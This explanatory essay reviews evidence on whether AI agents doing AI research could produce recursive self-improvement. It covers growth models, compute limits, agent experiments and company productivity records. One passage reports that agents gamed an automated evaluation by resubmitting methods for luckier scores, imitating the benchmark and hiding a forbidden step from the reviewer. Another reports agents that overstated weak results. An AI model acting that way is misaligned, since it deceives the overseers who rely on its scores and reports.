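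They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an earlier design, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350-fold. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from contributed another factor of 3.7, and it also mattered more in large runs. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. A further factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

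These results indicate that software progress depended on hardware. By the same calculation, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when researchers introduced it. The advantage later grew to 350-fold because researchers used the same design in larger training runs. That growth would not have happened if training compute had stayed at its 2017 level, so past estimates of r may be too high for a laboratory with fixed compute. For training runs as small as 10^16 calculations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain over about a decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

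Scale also affects which methods researchers discover. A method that works very well in a huge model may do no better than the existing method in a small test, or may even do worse. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, similarly found that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. Davidson adds that each increase in hardware gave researchers new easy discoveries, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would get no more of these.

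The 350-fold figure is extrapolated from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and a slight error in the measured trend would change it considerably. The experiments also leave out reasoning models and everything else developed since 2023. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only about a fifth of all algorithmic gains, though they acknowledged that this share could be too low if the transformer had made extra compute more useful.

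Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless regard the dependence on scale as conclusively shown. In an appendix, they describe an extreme version in which better algorithms raise capability only until efficiency catches up with training compute. After that, an AI could still discover much better algorithms, but nobody would have enough compute to use them until more chips arrived.

But the evidence also fits their other explanation, that researchers favoured methods for large runs because compute was growing. They argue that nobody knows of a design that would certainly produce superintelligence given enough chips because nobody has a reason to look for one that no one can afford to use or test. This is plausible, so slow progress in small models may reflect a lack of interest more than a lack of opportunities. However, nobody has measured how much a determined search for methods suited to small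 runs would find.

Laboratories have little reason to make that search now, since OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

### Better algorithms or better data

Some of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms comes from better training data. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that data accounts for most of that progress. If he is right, a million AI researchers might not help much, because they could invent new training methods by thinking but would still need good data to train models on.

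The evidence is mixed on how much data quality matters in the first stage of training, which uses text from the web. Gundlach and colleagues describe a large comparison in which one carefully filtered dataset reportedly made training ten times as efficient, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Even a tenfold improvement, though useful, is a small part of the 22,000-fold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering brings a one-time improvement, and they see more room for growth in the data for later training, which includes practice problems and simulated environments where a model learns by trial and error.

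They contrast Millidge's view with that of Ho and colleagues, who hold that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If a new method lets a model learn as much from one document as it used to learn from two, the method has the same effect as doubling the dataset. Research alone would then relieve the shortage of data.

AI could also produce data. Ho and Whitfill point out that it could check and filter existing material, write more varied problems and help build training environments, so an explosion remains possible even if most progress comes from data. But this work uses compute, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would ease its data shortage by worsening its compute shortage. Denain and Wu already list generating artificial data among research costs. Using AI to produce data would also work best for skills that a computer can test, such as programming,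 so data limits are another reason to expect a narrow acceleration before a broad one.

### Work that cannot happen in parallel

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by making the same goods twice over. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that doubling the inputs to research does not guarantee twice the output. If two teams write the same paper, the second copy adds almost nothing. To benefit from the second team, a laboratory has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

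The growth model's exponent λ accounts for effort wasted when researchers work in parallel, but it sets no upper limit on speed. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so three months of research would take about half an hour. No laboratory could test an idea and build on the result in that time. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by Trammell in which the current state of technology limits how much research can usefully happen at once. Extra researchers then add less and less until some of their discoveries raise the limit. Whether progress accelerates depends partly on how much each discovery raises the limit.

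Copies of one AI model may be easier to coordinate than people because they all start with the same knowledge. Smarter researchers may also need fewer steps to reach a result. But if each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, ten one-week experiments take ten weeks, no matter how many researchers there are.

### The length of a development cycle

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) studies the delay between improving an AI and benefiting from the improvement in later research. The model's feedback ratio is the amount by which better AI raises later research productivity, after any losses in testing and deployment, divided by the rate at which further improvements become harder. When the ratio is above one, a small lead grows from one development cycle to the next.

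With a ratio of 1.5, each cycle multiplies the lead by at most 1.5. The lead therefore takes at least 1.7 cycles to double, or a little over ten months if a cycle takes six months. More research effort brings a laboratory closer to this minimum, but only stronger feedback or a shorter cycle can reduce it. The six months is Burtsev's assumption about a plausible cycle. With a three-month cycle, the lead could double in about five months.

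The limit allows faster progress than it seems to. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so the lead that doubles is itself a number of doublings. Suppose an improvement lets an AI do research tasks at half the cost it would otherwise have reached. After ten months at the limit, the cost would be a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, after twenty months a sixteenth, and after thirty months 1/256. (The formula is meant for small leads, so it becomes less reliable as the lead grows.)

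A six-month delay does not rule out a hard takeoff either. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the feedback ratio rises above 5, and AI goes from his threshold for AGI to his threshold for superintelligence in about five and a half months, compared with 72 years in the scenario without feedback. He chose both thresholds and the strength of the feedback for illustration, so the scenarios show what is possible with a delay and are not forecasts.

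In practice, training accounts for a large part of the delay. Epoch AI puts the length of a new training run at roughly three months. It also found that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and it expects the longest runs to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. Eth and Davidson instead expect more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs once AI does the research.

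Shortening training runs uses up part of each gain in efficiency, but that part can be small. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.93 times as long as the last. A laboratory that shortened its training runs at the same rate, on the same chips, would use only about a tenth of each doubling to do so and could use the rest to train better models.

Training time would be a bigger obstacle at the start. If automation suddenly made software progress eight times as fast, as in Forethought's median guess, the first doubling of efficiency would take about eleven days. Cutting a three-month training run to eleven days would reduce its compute to an eighth, which offsets three doublings of efficiency. The laboratory could instead keep its long runs and, while waiting, work on improvements that don't need a new model, such as running the existing one more efficiently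 or training it further.

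## Experiments on AI systems that do AI research

An AI agent is a language model that works through a long task on its own, writing and running code and deciding what to do next. Researchers have begun giving agents real AI research problems and recording what the agents find and, less often, what the search costs. A discovery can easily be worth more than the computation used to find it, because a faster training method saves money every time someone uses it. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) sets a stricter criterion for recursive self-improvement. A system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue from one successor to the next.

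### How far an agent's money goes

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) reports that by April 2026 the contest had credited four recent records to AI agents.

In July, METR (2026) used the contest to introduce a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the researchers achieve more on larger ones.

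To find the horizon, METR first estimated what human progress costs. Two prolific contributors said that six of their records, which together cut training time by 9.8 per cent, had taken them about 140 hours. From this and other estimates, METR settled on roughly 16 hours for each one per cent reduction, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models five days and up to $10,000 each for chips and model use, starting from a record of 85.6 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions.

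At METR's rate, people would have achieved Opus 4.8's entire gain for about $3,750. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because METR ignored what people spend on chips, while experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs. The agents had 32 chips constantly available and probably used them wastefully. METR doubts that a thriftier set-up would change the horizons dramatically, since the agents ran out of good ideas before they ran out of money. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. If a one per cent gain costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400.

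Whether the search repaid its cost depends on how widely people can use the result. At a saving of 1.5 per cent, someone would have to spend about $670,000 on training with the new method to recover $10,000. Nobody spends that much on two-minute training runs, but a company with a $100 million run would recover the money 150 times over if the full gain carried over to its model. Much of the gain probably wouldn't carry over. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

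METR estimates that the human labour needed for each one per cent cut in training time stayed about the same while contributors halved that time from three minutes to one and a half. Taken literally, this puts β in the growth models close to zero, meaning that ideas did not get harder to find. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The labour figures come from contributors' memories and a language model's rough estimates, and they leave out background thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year.

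### Why running the agent twice does not double the gain

If an agent can beat people on a budget of $1,000, a laboratory might expect to get twice the gain by running it again. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it may get almost nothing. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, slowly. An agent picks much faster but reaches only the lower branches. If k is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share left on the tree is:

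k · e^(−hx − ay) + (1−k) · e^(−hx)

Here x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples. Agent spending appears only in the first term, so increasing it doesn't help find the high apples. Suppose the agent can reach 40 of 100 apples and finds them ten times as fast as people do, with h = 0.1 and a = 1 per $1,000.

| Budget | Apples picked by the agent alone | Apples picked by people alone |
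|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 35 | 18 |
| $5,000 | 40 | 39 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 63 |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $5,100, but a sensible laboratory would stop paying for the agent after about $1,800, because from then on it would find more apples by spending the next dollar on people.

This seriously challenges growth models in which better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, because a thousand extra copies of this agent would find the same 40 apples. Progress would come in jumps as each new generation of models reached a higher branch, though frequent releases might make it look smooth. The objection no longer applies once agents can reach everything that people can. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers for the same cost. At that point METR's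 two curves would no longer cross, so there would be no expenditure horizon to measure.

In the apple-picking model, agents grow taller by eating the apples they pick, and this loop sustains itself only if each centimetre of growth leads to at least one more. Suppose every extra centimetre of reach exposes two new apples, and each apple adds 0.4 centimetres to the next agent. A gain of one centimetre then leads to a gain of 0.8, then 0.64, and total growth never exceeds five centimetres. If each apple adds 0.6 centimetres instead, every gain is 1.2 times the last and growth accelerates. The result depends on how many easy improvements remain just above the agent's present reach, which nobody has counted. Even the present reach is uncertain, since Cunningham and Shetty put it at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

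In RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of research-engineering problems, every agent beat human experts when both had two hours, but the experts overtook the best agents at eight hours and kept improving. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger search, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks on a version of the speedrun. Contestants in this version try to reach a set target in the fewest training steps, and may change only the optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model during training) and a few related settings.

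The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. At an assumed $2 a chip-hour, that 2 per cent lead cost about $28,000, excluding the cost of the models. The agents were not fully independent, since staff intervened about 100 times and the winning recipe drew on methods that people published during the experiment. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

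Newer models get better results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that the latest generation could change METR's findings. A later leaderboard, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, compares 18 models on the optimiser contest, where the baseline is 3,290 steps and the human result is 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent of that gap, Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent and Claude Fable 5 closed 82 per cent. Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours and cut about as many again later in the run, so it kept improving for longer than METR's agents did. But no model matched the human result, which had improved by 390 steps since Prime Intellect's first experiment.

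### Savings that feed back into AI

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a small, practical example of an AI system improving the training of the models it runs on. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the versions that score best. Cunningham and Shetty report that it sped up an important kernel used in training Gemini by 23 per cent. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing power.

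These savings surely exceeded the cost of the search. A 0.7 per cent saving is worth $70 million for every $10 billion spent on computing. The effect on the next model is much smaller, because a kernel is only one part of training. If the kernel took 5 per cent of training time, a 23 per cent speed-up would shorten the whole run by about 0.9 per cent.

A saving of that size raises efficiency once but barely speeds up later progress. In the earlier growth example with r at 1.2, where AI does all the research, a one per cent rise in efficiency raises the growth rate by 0.1 per cent, so a doubling that would have taken 90 days arrives about two hours sooner. Doubling efficiency takes about 70 successive gains of one per cent. If ordinary research doubles efficiency every nine months, it adds one per cent about every four days, and AlphaEvolve would have to find a new saving that often to match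 it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies the same kind of search to an agent's own code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system builds a branching archive of self-modifying coding agents and keeps new versions according to their scores on two sets of programming tests. An agent that programs better should also be better at rewriting an agent, so the design is closer to Good's argument than AlphaEvolve is.

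However, the agents rewrite the program around a language model, and some parts of the search procedure never change. Better test scores also do not show that the next improvement now takes fewer resources, which is Sunehag's criterion. Researchers could test this by giving an early and a late version the same resources and comparing the improvements they find. The computation used by the search matters because the system must test every candidate, including those that fail, on programming tasks before deciding whether to keep it. A more skilful agent reduces this total only if it needs fewer attempts or less computation per attempt.

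AIDE2, which Weco built in 2026, improves the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop. It checks each change on separate benchmarks, which helps guard against improvements that work only on the test used to find them.

### Anthropic's tests of speed and judgement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports one of the steepest improvements on record, on a test the company repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

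The contrast with METR's 1.5 per cent comes largely from the starting code. Anthropic's code leaves a great deal to improve, whereas dozens of contributors had already spent two years improving the speedrun. Anthropic warns that its figure is not a real-world training speed-up and depends heavily on how much room the code leaves for improvement. The test does show how quickly Claude has improved at one kind of work. Anthropic does not say how much the computation cost.

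Anthropic's other test concerns judgement. The company searched real research sessions from early 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, chose between Claude's suggestion and the researcher's. Across 129 such moments, it chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

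The selection favours Claude, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A researcher who always followed Claude would therefore improve many weak decisions and probably make many good ones worse. The test doesn't measure whether Claude can tell weak decisions from good ones, and it scores suggestions without carrying them out.

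Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores run from zero, the weak supervisor's performance alone, to 100 per cent, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

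At METR's rate of $150 an hour, two 40-hour weeks of human work would cost $12,000, so the agents cost more in total but achieved far more. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which reduces its value to Anthropic. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Even so, if human effort limits progress, a search like this can speed it up without being efficient. Sunehag observes that the computation behind each improvement can rise while the human effort falls.

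### Opposite results from the same model

Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in two 2026 studies that reached opposite results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked it to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent would propose a method, write a short paper about it, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score from a separate program.

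The score combined three to five benchmarks and fell to zero if a method failed to improve on any one of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise.

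For comparison, 28 experienced researchers took up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents passed the best human idea on each problem after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also the highest scorer out of roughly 150, so luck inflated its score.

The search looks cheap for what the agents found. Each agent used about $4 of model time an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus about 75 chip-hours for training and the cost of scoring. By comparison, one researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours costs $1,200. The agents made small models behave better while keeping their abilities about the same, but nothing they found made the agents themselves better at research, so most of the work was not recursive self-improvement.

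In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5, working as the researcher, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples and brought its scores on the ten problems close to the released model's. Chen and colleagues caution that this result does not extend to alignment in general.

Kirgis and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 a task without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips to answer each one. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and gave them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

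Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent, so more money would not have solved the problem. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as important findings. They also asked AI reviewers for comments through dozens of revisions. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults the human authors later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of designing a better study.

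This last detail helps explain the difference between the two studies. Chen and colleagues' agents could try 150 methods and keep the one with the highest score, which takes little judgement. An agent whose evidence is called weak in a review isn't told which new experiment would be stronger, so it cannot improve by trying many small changes and keeping whichever scores best.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and found nearly all the same failures, so the model and software do not seem to explain the result. They plan further tests with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The rapid gains on the speedrun are a good reason to wait for those results before treating the failures as lasting.

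### When people work with AI

Most AI research today is done by people working with agents, and tests of agents alone do not measure how well that combination performs. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of AI assistance with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, published an account of the design. Each developer completed about 16 tasks from their normal work, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. METR could therefore compare the same people with and without help, instead of comparing enthusiasts with sceptics.

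METR now cites the trial as evidence that people using AI can perform worse than people working without it. However, the trial tested an earlier generation of tools and covered software maintenance, which is only part of research. In 2026, METR estimated a gain of about twofold, but it based that figure on developers' self-reports. Anthropic points out that METR's own research has found such reports to be too high. METR recommends great caution with the newer estimate and considers an accurate experiment very difficult to run, so the estimate does not clearly overturn the trial's result.

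A reliable trial would matter because METR expects people and agents together to do better than either alone, if people choose sensibly when to use the agents. In the apple-picking example, the agent could clear the lower branches while people worked on the higher ones. AI could then speed up research substantially even while autonomous agents had short expenditure horizons.

### The cost of checking an idea

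In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try to improve the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it tested about 700 changes over two days, each with a training run of about five minutes on one chip. About 20 changes worked, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent.

At an assumed $3 a chip-hour, the 700 tests would cost about $175. If every test required a $1 million training run, the same search would cost $700 million. A success rate of one in 35 is therefore excellent only when tests are cheap. METR notes that some changes to pretraining may not show their true effect until a company has spent millions of dollars on compute.

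A test that takes few resources to run also has to be reliable, because an agent that tries hundreds of ideas will find some that succeed by luck. To remove such errors, METR ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, while others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Better agents may find more real improvements, but they may also get better at exploiting a flawed test, and guarding against that adds to the resources needed for checking.

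METR expects that work on the later stages of training, on running finished models and on the software around them can be checked with few resources, so a narrow acceleration would probably begin in those areas.

The main way to avoid expensive checks is to find ideas in small models that also work in large ones. In October 2024, human contributors to the speedrun developed an optimiser called Muon, which cut training time there by 21 per cent. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. The AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe were smaller. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2 per cent, and another combined two operations on the chip and saved about 0.9 per cent.

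## What AI companies' own records show

Experiments on AI agents cover only a few problems chosen in advance, while AI companies' records cover the everyday work of their staff and models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish some of these records. They concern three quantities that are easy to confuse: how much of the work AI does, how much more researchers produce with its help, and how fast the resulting models improve. If AI wrote all of a laboratory's code but a shortage of chips was limiting the research, AI's share of the work would be large, but the laboratory's models would improve no faster than before.

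### How much of the work AI does

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Its share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code. The 80 per cent figure covers lines that reach production, while estimates of 90 per cent or more from Anthropic's leaders also include scripts and experimental code.

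In September, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index to try to capture who decided what to write, which a share of lines doesn't show. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

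Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where AI would find a problem, decide how to solve it, and build, test and deploy the solution.

The rise to 26 per cent is fast, but it implies a fairly modest gain in speed. If the index measures shares of working time, and people spent no time on the tasks Claude led, they would do 74 per cent of the old work themselves. The same staff could then finish about 1.35 times as much. Supervision takes time, which reduces the gain, although AI also saves some time on the tasks at AL3.

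Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. If a newer model rated the same work higher than an older one did, the index would rise even if the company's way of doing research had not changed.

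In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can handle clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that, on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

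OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up published in November, estimates that between March and October the agents' success rate without human help rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight. So a month after OpenAI announced an intern that could handle several days of work, its agents still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of the longer tasks.

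The rates also vary greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded alone in 79 per cent of cases when monitoring training runs, 35 per cent when launching them, and 25 per cent when writing code to run finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports the last figure as a 75 per cent failure rate. That is too harsh, because some of the remaining tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in.

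This variation makes the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For example, a laboratory might give its agents only two kinds of task, monitoring runs and writing code for finished models, with the success rates above. If monitoring grew from 10 to 40 per cent of the tasks, the overall rate would rise from 30 to 47 per cent with no improvement in the agents. The overall rate could also understate improvement if researchers gave better agents harder work.

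The November report also includes researchers' accounts of where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

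These are recollections from a few employees, but they concern the part of research that AI has been slowest to take over. If the change in pretraining is real, it matters more than another rise in the share of code that AI writes, because a laboratory whose agents only carry out human ideas can't speed up for long without more people to come up with ideas.

### How much more researchers produce

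In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Daily output per engineer had stayed flat for the company's first four years. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores the quality of the code.

Part of the eightfold rise in daily code output per engineer is probably bulk that took little effort to produce. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of the new total, the other 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times an engineer's whole daily output in 2024, and engineers have surely not started typing faster. Anthropic says the lines it cannot attribute to Claude include automatically generated files.

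Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If an engineer used to spend 40 per cent of the week writing code and now does it eight times as fast, the whole week's work takes 65 per cent as long, so the engineer is about 1.5 times as fast overall. As Anthropic's staff produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. The company now has Claude review every change as well, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so people still have to find the rest.

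Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026. Their median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar figure from that model's system card, the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities and risks. They also cite a METR survey of technical workers, published in May, that found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The two groups had different jobs and used different tools, so both could be roughly right about their own experience.

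Such answers probably overstate the gain. Respondents have to imagine doing the same work without AI, which becomes harder with time. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. People may also count work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would probably not have paid for that, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's work. The March poll asked only about projects that staff would have worked on anyway, but Anthropic suspects that many respondents did not think carefully about such details and expects the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold.

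In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) was more critical of an earlier company survey of model use, concluding that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it does not assess the Mythos Preview poll. However, a larger sample and a better model would not by themselves make people's answers more accurate.

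OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, which may be an easier question to answer. The median answers were 40 per cent of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If a team of ten would accept losing four people to keep its agents, six people with agents are worth about ten without, an uplift of roughly 1.7 times. That is within METR's range and well below Anthropic's fourfold figure.

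The effect on overall research is smaller still, since research also needs experiments. With Ho and Whitfill's weights of one-third for labour and two-thirds for compute, a 1.7-fold uplift to labour raises total research effort by about 19 per cent. The employees' answer about compute implies a rise of about 27 per cent. Both calculations rest on hypothetical choices by employees who like their tools, and on the assumption that labour and compute can partly replace each other. They still suggest that by late 2026 agents were valuable to research but had not transformed its pace.

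Anthropic's own judgement is compatible with this. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026). This doesn't contradict the fourfold figure from March, which covers only the work people do and not the compute for experiments.

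Anthropic nevertheless argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because each researcher can now direct far more work. That conclusion is too strong. Doubling every researcher's output would speed up progress only once. For the gains to compound, each new model would have to raise output again, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The uplift figures compare working with AI to working without it, so they don't show how much the next model would add.

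### Whether the models improve faster

If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, models should eventually improve faster. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

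The 2.4-point gap between the two figures is weak evidence of an acceleration, because they cover different periods and come from two versions of the index that may not measure the same thing. Companies add their own tests to the index. Anthropic, for example, uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and the reference page *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

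It is more useful to compare the observed gain of 14 to 16 ECI points a year with what ordinary growth in inputs would produce. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each 2.7-fold rise in effective compute adds 6.5 points. At that rate, algorithms that become three times as efficient every year add about 7 points a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which adds another 9 or 10. If it now grows only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, it adds about 8. The total is 15 to 18 points a year, which is enough to account for the observed gain without any extra contribution from AI. This comparison is rough, because data on training compute since 2024 are scarce and the estimate for algorithms dates from that year.

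The timing also counts against a large effect so far. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around 2024, with the first reasoning models. Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code then, so coding agents can't have caused the change. Since then Claude's share of the code has risen from a few per cent to more than 80 per cent, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen at a roughly steady rate. AI's help might have offset a slowdown as ideas became harder to find, in which case the feedback would be real but would only have kept progress steady.

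It is less clear whether the index could detect a moderate acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human researchers at a single laboratory make its algorithms about four times as efficient each year. The essay then presents hypothetical cases of how much automated researchers might raise that rate. The table converts these cases into ECI points, at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency.

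| Effect of automated research | Efficiency gain per year | ECI points a year from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 9 |
| Slight | 4.8 times | 10 |
| Substantial | 8 times | 14 |
| Extreme | 40 times | 24 |

The extreme case would add about 15 points to the yearly gain, roughly doubling the present trend, and would be obvious. The slight case would add about one point, which is less than the difference between OpenAI's slope and Epoch AI's. The records therefore rule out a dramatic acceleration so far, but not a small one.

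Models also come out some time after the research that goes into them. Much of the rise in agent use came after the spring of 2026, and at Anthropic the share of work that Claude leads was still below 1 per cent in February. If greater agent use improves algorithms, the improvement may appear only in models that come out in 2027, so a steady slope up to autumn 2026 is mostly evidence about the research of 2025.

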